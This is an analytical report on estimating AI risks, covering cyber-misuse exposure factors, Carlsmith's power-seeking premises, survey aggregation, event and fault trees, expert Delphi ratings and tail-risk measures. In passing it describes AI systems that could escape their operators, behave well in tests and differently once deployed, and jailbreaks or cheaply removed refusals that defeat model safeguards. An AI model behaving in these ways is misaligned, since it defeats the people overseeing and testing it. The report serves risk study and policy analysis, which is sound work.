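With all these changes combined (the lowest baseline, no added harm in tiers 1 and 2, and only two in ten network attacks completed), public access would still add $1.25 billion. The conclusion fails only if the harm in tier 3 also nearly disappears, or if the team's assumptions about additional attacks are far too high. At the lowest baseline, these assumptions would have to be more than 13 times too high in every tier.

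The conclusion about vetted access is much more fragile. At the central baseline, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to stay below $1 billion. The team's factors for vetted access work out at about 0.5%, but no measurements support them. If all five were a little over three times higher, vetted access would exceed $1 billion. With a baseline of $1 trillion, factors only 1.6 times higher would be enough. The team recognise this and call the 1.5% a target for auditors to check, not evidence that any existing scheme achieves it.

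They split each exposure factor into parts:

exposure = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

The first four parts multiply, so a developer can make up for weak identity checks with good monitoring or tight limits on use. Leakage, which covers routes around the controls such as stolen accounts, is added separately. If leakage amounts to 2% of public exposure across all tiers, improving the other parts cannot bring the total down to 1.5%.

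Vetted access could add more than $1 billion a year, even though the table shows it below that at all three baselines. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) recommends treating alternative scenarios as one more variable in a single analysis instead of reporting a separate result for each. As a rough version of this, suppose the baseline follows a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Suppose also, for illustration, that the exposure factors for vetted access could all be up to ten times too high or too low, again with 90% confidence. Vetted access then has about a 15% chance of adding more than $1 billion a year.

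On a logarithmic scale, exposure accounts for 80% of the variance in this calculation and the baseline for 20%. The baseline would have the longest bar in a tornado chart for public access, but it matters far less than exposure for the decision about vetted access. Measuring how often identity checks fail, criminals take over approved accounts and jailbreaks succeed would do more to settle that decision than a better estimate of global cybercrime.

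## How loss-of-control estimates depend on the structure of the argument

No AI system has ever permanently escaped human control, so forecasters have no record comparable to ransomware payments, or to the past epidemics that show roughly how many people a new disease can kill. The years before anyone could build a system capable of escaping are poor evidence about what such a system would do. Forecasters therefore list the things that would have to be true for humans to lose control, estimate the probability of each one given those before it, and multiply. These probabilities are degrees of belief, not measured rates, and the answer can depend on how the forecaster divides up the argument as well as on the numbers.

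### Six premises and a 5% estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long run, by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He worries that such a system may seek power even if nobody intended it to, because power helps with almost any goal.

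The table gives his probability for each premise, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the overall risk if only that premise's probability is raised, by ten percentage points or to 100%, whichever is lower.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Overall risk if this rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 5.9% |
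| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 6.4% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 5.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 6.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying his figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 5.1%. Changing any one of them by ten points makes little difference, but raising all six by ten points (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%, and lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. The high result is nearly eight times the low one, and few people could rule out ten-point shifts on questions like these.

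Carlsmith reports that his low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Faster AI progress alone would not explain the change, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain and the rest stayed the same. He had probably become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises.

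### The average and the typical result

A forecaster who is unsure of each premise can replace the single numbers with ranges and simulate the result. The mean can then differ from the median, the value that half of the results fall below. In an invented example, a catastrophe requires two premises to be true, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, the risk is 1% in a quarter of cases, 9% in half of them and 81% in the remaining quarter. The mean is 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities (50% × 50%). But the median is only 9%, because one low probability makes the product low even when the other is high.

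Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applies this idea to a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts to some degree. The questions resembled Carlsmith's premises, but they assumed that someone would invent advanced AI, set no 2070 deadline and excluded deliberate misuse. Bates drew one answer to each question at random, from any respondent, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The same survey supports very different figures:

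| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk, averaged | 23.2% |
| Average answer to each question, multiplied | 18.7% |
| Mean of the simulated results | 9.7% |
| Median of the simulated results | Just under 3% |
| Geometric mean of the simulated odds | 1.6% |

Bates presents the 1.6% as the best estimate. It is calculated by converting each simulated probability to odds (20% becomes 1 to 4), multiplying all the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and converting the result back to a probability. This average gives great weight to very small probabilities. It can be a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts of one event, but it's the wrong figure for calculating expected harm. About 5% of the simulated probabilities are 50% or higher. If those results have a 5% chance of being right, they alone add at least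 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6%.

The estimated risk fell from 18.7% to 9.7% because the answers were averaged differently, not because of the simulation itself. Bates had reached 18.7% by averaging the odds for each question, which gave extra weight to answers such as 99%. In a simulation with independent draws, the mean of the products equals the product of the ordinary means.

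The low median is still useful. It means that most combinations of the respondents' answers give a small risk, while a minority give a very large one, which the average alone doesn't show. A government would presumably respond differently to a 1% risk than to a 50% risk, so research that could distinguish the two situations would be valuable.

Readers of the essay raised a more serious objection, that Bates had mixed answers from different people. Someone who expects AI to be hard to make safe may also expect it to be hard to contain. In the invented example, if the two premises are always both low or both high, the risk is either 1% or 81% and its mean rises from 25% to 41%. The mean also rises in the survey, from 9.7% to about 17%, if each respondent's six answers are kept together, although missing answers make the comparison inexact. Murray and colleagues kept each expert's figures together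 in their cyber model for the same reason.

Whether to keep a respondent's answers together depends on why they agree. Separating them destroys information if they follow from one coherent view of how AI works, but mixing them removes some of the bias if the respondent is generally gloomy. Bates acknowledges that the method works badly when answers are correlated.

### Different structures for the same danger

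Researchers have paid more attention to the probabilities in loss-of-control arguments than to their structure. Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for every step and found eleven, all with the same structure. One was Carlsmith's argument, and the other ten were reviews of it that used the reviewers' own probabilities.

In a chain like Carlsmith's, safety is the default because a catastrophe happens only if every premise is true. Some critics reverse this and ask what would have to go right. Suppose there are six steps, each with a 60% chance given those before it. The risk is 4.7% if all six are needed for a catastrophe, but 95.3% if all six are needed to avoid one. The steps in the two versions would be different claims, so this doesn't prove that either version is correct. But a person who gives middling answers to every question will get a low or high risk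 depending on which version they are shown.

A chain of premises also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound because a catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Someone who took the other routes more seriously could add more. Three independent routes with a 5% risk each, for instance, give a combined risk of 14.3%.

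Accounting for timing can also change the estimate. In Carlsmith's argument, the difficulty of building safe systems is a single premise that is either true or false. But researchers might solve the problem some years after the first dangerous systems appear and before those systems cause a catastrophe. A follow-up model based on Bates's survey draws dates for a catastrophe, for a complete solution to the safety problem and for unrelated disasters such as nuclear war, then records which comes first. Its estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is 6.7%, compared with 9.8% from the simple chain.

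The respondents' median date for a solution was 2060, slightly later than their median date of 2054 to 2057 for a catastrophe, so a model that used only the medians would always put the solution too late. Drawing from all the dates gives some weight to the views of the roughly one-fifth of respondents who expected the solution first. The model that does this also suggests that inventing advanced AI in 2070 instead of 2024 would roughly halve the risk. Both results depend on the assumption that a solution would reduce the risk to zero. Part of the fall to 6.7% is also not reassuring, because it comes from cases in which some other disaster happens before an AI catastrophe could.

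The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built Carlsmith's argument into a larger model. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the project combined an "inside view", which uses his premises and reasons from the details of the case, with an "outside view", which starts from more general prior probabilities. The estimate then also depends on the weight given to each view. In an invented example with an inside view of 5% and an outside view of 1%, equal weights give 3%, while a weight of 90% on the outside view gives 1.4%.

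The same chapter recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. A network can show one cause acting at several points. For instance, competition between companies could both strengthen the incentive to build powerful systems and make companies less careful about deploying them. Drawing the network doesn't change the answer if the conditional probabilities were already right, but it can help people notice a connection they had overlooked.

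Restating an argument can alter it by accident. The chapter attributes premises and probabilities to Carlsmith that differ from his own. The probabilities it lists multiply to 6.4%, but it gives the overall probability as 5%.

### Whether to multiply at all

One objection to long chains of premises is that people are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If a forecaster never gives a premise more than 80%, the overall estimate can be at most 51% with three premises and 26% with six, even if every premise is almost certainly true. A writer could therefore lower the estimate by dividing the same argument into more premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

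People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gives 65% to the premise about $1 trillion of damage because he has already assumed that unsafe systems are tempting to deploy. Someone who forgot that assumption might say 30%, which would lower the overall risk from 5.1% to 2.4%.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases exist but points out that using fewer premises can hide how much has to go wrong, and that some events do require many things to happen. As a check, he rewrote his argument with only three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%. He also rewrote it as a case for things going well and got a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He considers these weak checks because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

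The survey provides some evidence for both sides. Respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% for the multiplied answers, and the gap was wider among the self-described experts (39.1% against 29.6%). Either the chain lowered the estimate artificially, or the respondents were thinking of routes that it leaves out. But the chain also helped to show where the experts and the full group disagreed, which direct estimates alone would not have done. The two gave similar answers to most questions but differed over whether AI would go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, with the experts averaging 75.9% and the full group 57.0%. On a logarithmic scale, that question accounts for about 60% of the difference between their multiplied estimates.

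This seems a good reason to keep the steps but distrust the probability obtained by multiplying them. A forecaster can also ask for a direct estimate of the overall probability, and treat a large gap between the two figures as a sign that the argument omits a route to loss of control or that some of the conditional probabilities are wrong.

### What evidence can change

There is no record of past losses, but incidents and test results can still change the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. Evidence of growing ability bears most directly on the first, that someone will be able to build the systems he describes. METR finds that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing rapidly, which makes this premise more likely to be true. Even certainty about it, however, would raise his original estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%. Anyone who argues for a much higher figure needs evidence about how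 such systems behave and whether people could stop them.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises the evidence under claims close to Carlsmith's, but adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well during tests and differently afterwards, so it could look attractive to deploy even if it were unsafe. A convincing demonstration that systems have this knowledge would therefore support Carlsmith's third premise. Raising the probability of that premise from 40% to 60% would increase the overall risk to 7.7%.

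Some forecasters have said in advance how warnings would change their estimates. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, McCaslin and colleagues found in 2024 that experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 17%. The experts would raise this to 31.6% if AI caused an "administrative disempowerment" by 2030, and lower it to 14.3% if it did not. Their estimate would be 23.4% if there was a warning by 2050 that involved AI seeking power, and 10.5% if there was not. As with the conditional forecasts of epidemics, the experts might react differently to a real warning.

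An incident can also move the premises in opposite directions. Carlsmith expects early failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Suppose an AI system escapes its operators and does serious damage before they shut it down. A forecaster might then raise the third premise from 40% to 60% and the fourth from 65% to 75%, which would bring Carlsmith's total to 8.9%. If the forecaster also expected governments to respond well and so lowered the fifth premise from 40% to 30%, the total would be 6.7%. Lowering the fifth premise to 20% would bring the total to 4.4%, which is less than before the incident.

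## Scenarios and how they are reported

Carlsmith's six premises describe one course of events that ends in catastrophe. Risk analysts call such a path from hazard to harm a "scenario", but they also use the word for two other things. One is a future state of AI progress, such as a world in which AI systems do most AI research by 2030. The other is a severe event that planners assume has happened, to find out whether a government or company could cope.

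A scenario that describes a sequence of steps can support a probability estimate if there is evidence about those steps. A scenario that describes a possible future helps show how an estimate would change if AI progressed faster or slower. A scenario that assumes an event has happened can expose gaps in a response plan, but it gives no information about how likely the event is, because the planners chose it.

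### Event trees and fault trees

Touzet and colleagues recommend that a path specify the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that might stop those events, and the final harm. Safety engineers have two standard diagrams for working out such a path.

An event tree starts with one event and works forward through a series of yes-or-no questions. In the team's example, a company releases a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. Do criminals adapt it for attacks? If so, do existing defences catch the attacks? If not, do the attackers compromise critical infrastructure? With invented probabilities of 80%, 90% and 5% for a "yes", the tree has four endings:

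| Ending | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody adapts the model | 0.2 | 20% |
| Defences catch the attacks | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |
| Attacks get through but spare critical infrastructure | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.95 | 7.6% |
| Attackers compromise critical infrastructure | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.4% |

A single chain of premises would give only the 0.4%. The tree also covers the milder outcomes and shows how much the outcome depends on the defences. If they caught 80% of attacks instead of 90%, the worst ending would be twice as likely.

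Touzet and colleagues warn against treating repeated attacks as independent, since criminals whose first 100 attempts fail will probably change the next one. A tree that uses a fixed 90% probability for every attempt would then underestimate the chance that an attack eventually gets through.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backward to its causes. It joins causes with AND if all of them are necessary and with OR if any one is enough. In an invented example, a terrorist gets weapons advice from a model if a jailbreak defeats both the model's training to refuse and a separate filter on its answers, or if the terrorist has a stolen copy of the model. Suppose these failures have probabilities of 20%, 10% and 1%, and are independent:

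P(advice) = 1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.1) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 3%

Minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. The two here are joint failure of the refusal training and the filter, and theft on its own. This list shows, without any numbers, that theft bypasses both safeguards. The tree also shows that the assumption of independence matters for the joint failure. If every jailbreak that defeats the filter also defeats the refusal training, the chance of both failing is 10% instead of 2%, and the total rises to about 11%.

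### What a path leaves out

A tree contains only events that its builders thought of, and they choose the attacker, target and method before they draw it. When SaferAI chose its nine cyber scenarios, for instance, it favoured attacks that were already common, so their total would leave out a new type of attack.

A scenario can exclude a large part of the risk by limiting which attackers it covers. Righetti's bioterrorism model leaves out attacks directed by states. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The model would still omit this risk even if its estimates of what individuals can do were better.

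The choice of attack method also matters. Much of the research on AI and terrorism concerns biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but terrorists mostly use guns and bombs. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who described using AI to work out new tactics and learn from failed attacks. It also reports that US government investigators got viable plans for attacks, including bombings, from four leading chatbots.

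Breaking Defense (2026) published a call for AI companies to treat such conventional threats as similarly important to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is right, a model built around one spectacular attack could miss many small increases in harm. The interviews show why leaving a method out of a risk model shouldn't be treated as estimating its risk at zero. They can't settle which danger is larger, since they don't show how many more people died because of AI.

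Adding detail to a path makes it easier to examine, but can only lower its probability. An attack on a power company by a criminal gang using stolen passwords cannot be more likely than an attack on a power company by anyone. Readers can easily judge the detailed version more likely, because it is easier to imagine.

### Futures with different rates of progress

The probabilities in a tree also depend on how capable AI is at the time. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats slower, steady and much faster progress up to 2030 as plausible. The OECD's work on AI trajectories to 2030 describes four possibilities, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Neither assigns probabilities to these possibilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asks forecasters what they expect under slow, moderate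 and rapid progress, and how likely each pace is.

With those probabilities, an analyst can combine the futures into one estimate:

expected harm = Σ P(future) × expected harm in that future

Suppose a type of attack would cause $100 million of harm a year under slow progress, $200 million under moderate progress and $600 million under rapid progress. If these scenarios have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, expected harm is $250 million a year. Moving 20 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress raises it to $330 million. Without probabilities, a reader knows only that expected harm is between $100 million and $600 million, and may use the middle scenario's $200 million, which is lower than both expected values.

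The calculation works only if the scenarios don't overlap and together cover everything that could happen. No real future will match a detailed scenario exactly, so forecasters have to judge which one comes closest. Measurable features, such as a doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete, make this easier. But that doubling time doesn't specify how quickly criminals would use the new abilities.

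*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) builds scenarios from six pairs of opposites, including whether the harm is intended or unintended and whether AI has already begun to improve itself repeatedly (recursive self-improvement). Each class of crisis uses three of the pairs, which gives eight combinations. Recursive self-improvement is one of the three for loss of control but not for biological crises, so planners who followed this scheme would not separately consider a biological attack before and after AI began improving itself. The scheme helps planners avoid preparing for the same crisis eight times, but the eight combinations aren't equally likely.

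### What 272 experts rated

Scenarios can also differ in policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

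For each risk and each future, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the five with the highest average severity:

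| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

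Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

These are averages of people's beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated real-world frequencies. The intervals indicate how much the averages might vary across samples of similar experts, so they would not reveal a bias shared by the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Forecasting tournaments produced far lower figures, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes (800 million deaths in one of them), so the comparison can't show whether, or by how much, the panel overestimates.

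The counts of 18 and five are also less certain than they look. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. If one of those 34 experts moved all 100 points from catastrophic to a lower level, the average for environmental harm would fall by about 3 percentage points, from 12% to 9%. The interval for false information already extends below 10%, which the team chose as a reference level for comparing the risks, not as an objective threshold.

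A larger problem is that very different outcomes count as catastrophic on the severity scale. The $100 billion threshold doesn't require a single event, so an expert could reasonably count losses of $20 billion a year for five years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimated added cybercrime losses of $67.9 billion a year for public access, and at that rate they would pass $100 billion in about 18 months. The 21% estimate for weapons and cyberattacks might be low for an expert who had such losses in mind, but it would be alarmingly high for one who imagined a million deaths.

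The levels also don't match across types of harm. If each life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion don't fit any level, because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test without extending the level below it.

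### Adding up overlapping risks

The 24 categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people using AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers the abilities that make mass harm possible, through misuse or by accident. An AI-assisted biological attack could count under both. Some categories are also causes of others. Competition might lead a company to release an unsafe model that a terrorist then uses to make a weapon. In an event tree this would be one path ending in one catastrophe, but in the survey it could raise the ratings of three categories.

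It would therefore be a mistake to add the ratings or treat them as independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But if every catastrophe in the survey also counted as a case of dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The survey can't show where the panel's view lies between these figures, because the team did not ask for a joint probability. The team warns readers not to infer that the experts think at least one catastrophe is likely.

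Coverage of the study left out some of this caution. The trade publication IDM began its report with the claim that the panel had found "a very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years. MIT Sloan used the heading "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds". The paper makes a similar comparison, noting that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. But applying such a framework requires an estimate for a defined event, and the survey's "catastrophe" covers ten types of harm.

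The effect of mitigations is even harder to interpret. The team kept the description short to avoid steering the answers, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The risks with the highest initial ratings also had the most room to fall. The drop from 21.5% to 12% is therefore weak evidence about what any particular law or safeguard would achieve. The survey better supports the more modest conclusion that specialists in many areas of AI risk don't consider catastrophe by 2030 a remote possibility, but disagree sharply about how likely it is.

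### Attacks assumed for planning

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines extreme harm without estimating its probability. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that something has gone badly wrong and works out how it could have happened. This one looks at how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It contains two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

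In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, co-author Stephen Casper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some frontier AI laws but are far below the catastrophic level in the MIT study, where 60 deaths would be "substantial" and a $1 billion loss "severe", the third and fourth of the five levels. A reader could easily assume that estimates for "major" in one study and "catastrophic" in the other measure the same thing.

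Casper predicts that the attackers will probably use either an open-weight model, which anyone can download, or a closed model with poor safeguards. Developers of closed models can combine refusal training, filters and monitoring of users. With an open model, someone can remove the refusals for a few thousand dollars at most, or find a copy with them already removed. Casper estimates that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 such copies. If the prediction is right, better filters on the leading closed models would do little to prevent the attack, and a government could act on that without knowing how likely the attack is.

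The study is much less useful for judging how soon an attack might come. Casper considers the risk credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and thinks something will happen eventually. Neither statement can be checked as a probability for a stated year could be. The prediction about the type of model is easier to check, but only after an attack, and years without one would not count against it. The focus on cyber, biological and chemical attacks also excludes a bombing planned with a chatbot's help, even if it killed more than 50 people.

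Exercises test the response more directly. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven two-hour games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acted as US policymakers. In the scenario, China used anger about job losses and AI safety to stir up unrest, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to establish quickly enough who was responsible in order to respond, and they found gaps in coordination between federal and state officials. Those gaps would matter in many other crises, so the finding is useful even if this campaign is very unlikely. Insurers similarly use assumed events to check whether they could pay many claims at once.

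### The dispute over probabilities

Climate researchers have argued since at least 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. That year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider called for probabilities because he worried that readers of the United Nations climate panel's emissions scenarios would otherwise make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that future emissions depend on human choices, so nobody could estimate their probability from repeated observations as a natural scientist would.

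Schneider's worry turned out to be reasonable. RCP8.5, the highest-emissions pathway in a later set, was designed as a high-end case, but many studies called it "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in 2020 that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and had become increasingly implausible. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that total emissions had so far followed it closely and that it was still useful for planning up to mid-century. Both arguments have merit, since the pathways differ little in their early years and a close match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100.

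The MIT study also uses the label "business as usual", and its 21.5% could likewise be misread as a forecast. The label describes a condition that the team set, not a prediction of what companies and governments will do. The Gazette notes that OpenAI has since announced a pause in training its most advanced models because of safety concerns. This already looks like a departure from the practices of 2025. To get a forecast, a reader has to weight the study's scenarios by the probability that mitigations happen. If that probability is 50%, the study's figures for dangerous capabilities combine to about 17%.

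There are still good reasons to leave probabilities out. Governments and companies will partly decide which future happens, and a minister choosing whether to introduce safeguards needs to know how the futures with and without them compare, rather than how likely the ministry is to act. A number may also draw attention away from the reasoning behind it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, argues for careful study of the pathways and assumptions behind seemingly precise estimates. Some exercises also don't need a probability, such as one that tests whether officials can reach each other at night.

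The case for scenarios without probabilities is weaker when someone has to choose between dangers. No government can prepare equally for every imaginable event, and people still make judgments about probability when a scenario leaves it out. A ministry that spends its whole budget on biological attacks has implicitly judged them more likely, more harmful or easier to prevent than the alternatives. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios without estimates can't support real decisions about risks, costs and benefits.

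Verbal bands may be a compromise. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses terms such as "realistic possibility" and "likely or probable" for increases in the number of terrorist attempts, their success rate and their severity. It finds, with low confidence, a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would increase all three. Bands avoid false precision but are hard to combine. If three increases each had a 45% chance and were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one. The bands also describe how likely an increase is but not how large, so a "likely" increase could be 2% or tenfold.

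A planner can sometimes avoid the problem by working out how high a probability would have to be to change the decision:

break-even probability = cost of preparing ÷ loss that preparing would prevent if the event happened

If preparing for an attack costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of damage, it is worth doing whenever the attack has more than a 5% chance of happening. Experts whose estimates range from 10% to 40% would all support preparing. If their estimates range from 1% to 20%, they still have to find out which of them is right.

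## Tail-risk measures and what each leaves out

The break-even calculation treats the loss from an attack as a single amount. But one attack might cost $2 million and another $2 billion, and a planner has to decide how much weight to give the rare, expensive ones. The usual ways to summarise such a spread are expected harm, exceedance probability, value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES), and they can disagree completely. The earlier comparison of a steady loss of $20 million a year with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $20 billion catastrophe is an example:

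| Measure | Steady loss | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year | 0% | 0.1% |
| 99% VaR | $20 million | $0 |
| 99% ES | $20 million | $2 billion |

Judged by VaR, the catastrophe is the safer of the two.

### Definitions and origins

Write L for the loss, either from one event or over a year, and α for a confidence level such as 99%. The definitions are:

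expected harm = E[L]

exceedance probability at x = P(L > x)

VaR at level α = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ α

ES at level α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

In the example, the 99% ES is the average loss over the worst 1% of years. A tenth of those years bring the $20 billion loss and the rest bring none, so the ES is $2 billion.

An exceedance curve plots P(L > x) for every x. Insurers use such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and safety engineers in the chemical industry draw a version that shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. The risk curve that Kaplan and Garrick wanted is also an exceedance curve. A reader can get the other measures from the curve. VaR is the loss at which it falls to 1 − α, and for losses that are never negative, expected harm is the area under it. Its drawback is that two curves can cross, leaving the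 reader to decide which risk is worse.

VaR and ES come from finance, where regulators use them to set how much capital a bank must hold. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats the mean, VaR and ES as weighted averages of the losses at each percentile. The mean weights every percentile equally, VaR puts all the weight on one, and ES spreads it evenly over the worst percentiles.

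### Why bank regulators replaced VaR

In May 2012, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed replacing VaR with ES for market risk, the risk of losses when market prices move. Its main reason was VaR's "inability to capture 'tail risk'" (quoted in Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024, *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*). The committee expected some practical difficulties with ES but thought the benefits outweighed them. The change became part of the Basel III banking rules.

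Adding VaR figures can also understate the combined risk. Suppose two independent types of attack each have a 0.8% chance per year of costing $100 million. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, so an analyst who added the two figures would report no tail risk. But there is about a 1.6% chance that at least one attack happens, so the 99% VaR for both together is $100 million. The 99% ES is $80 million for each type and about $101 million for both together, so adding the separate ES figures gives a cautious estimate of $160 million.

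ES can also understate risk by letting gains offset losses. Herdegen and colleagues call a measure sensitive to large losses if any position that can lose money becomes unacceptable once it is large enough. In general, neither VaR nor ES meets this condition, because making a position 1,000 times larger multiplies the measure by 1,000 but doesn't change its sign, which determines whether the position is acceptable. For example, a hypothetical investment gains $1 million 99.9% of the time and loses $5 million otherwise. In the worst 1% of cases it still gains $0.4 million on average, so it is acceptable under ES. Scaled up 1,000 times, it has a 0.1% chance of losing $5 billion and is still acceptable.

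Herdegen and colleagues find that when there are only losses, expected shortfall (ES) is sensitive to large losses but value at risk (VaR) is not. Estimates of harm from AI usually count only losses. If a developer subtracted a model's economic benefits from its harms before calculating ES, the result would no longer be reliably sensitive to large losses.

### Two distributions with the same mean and VaR

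The Pareto distribution is the standard example of a heavy tail:

P(L > x) = (m / x)^a

Here m is the smallest possible loss and a is an exponent, with lower values giving a heavier tail. For exponents above 1, the other measures follow from the formula:

mean = m × a / (a − 1)

VaR = m × (1 − α)^(−1/a)

ES = VaR × a / (a − 1)

Suppose the smallest loss is $2 million and the exponent is 1.25. The mean loss per event is $10 million, the 99% VaR is about $80 million, and the 99% ES is five times that. A lognormal distribution can have the same mean and the same 99% VaR, yet its ES is only about a third as large:

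| Measure, per event | Pareto, exponent 1.25 | Lognormal | Pareto, exponent 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $10 million | $10 million | $22 million |
| 95% VaR | $22 million | $35 million | $30 million |
| 99% VaR | $80 million | $80 million | $132 million |
| 99.9% VaR | $502 million | $200 million | $1.07 billion |
| 99% ES | $398 million | $131 million | $1.45 billion |
| Share of the mean from the worst 1% of events | 40% | 13% | 66% |
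| Chance of a loss above $1 billion | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 210,000 | 1 in 930 |

The mean and the 99% VaR alone cannot distinguish the Pareto distribution with exponent 1.25 from the lognormal, although a billion-dollar loss is about 90 times as likely under the Pareto. Even assuming a lognormal shape does not identify the distribution, because a second, far more skewed lognormal has the same mean and VaR, and its ES is $869 million.

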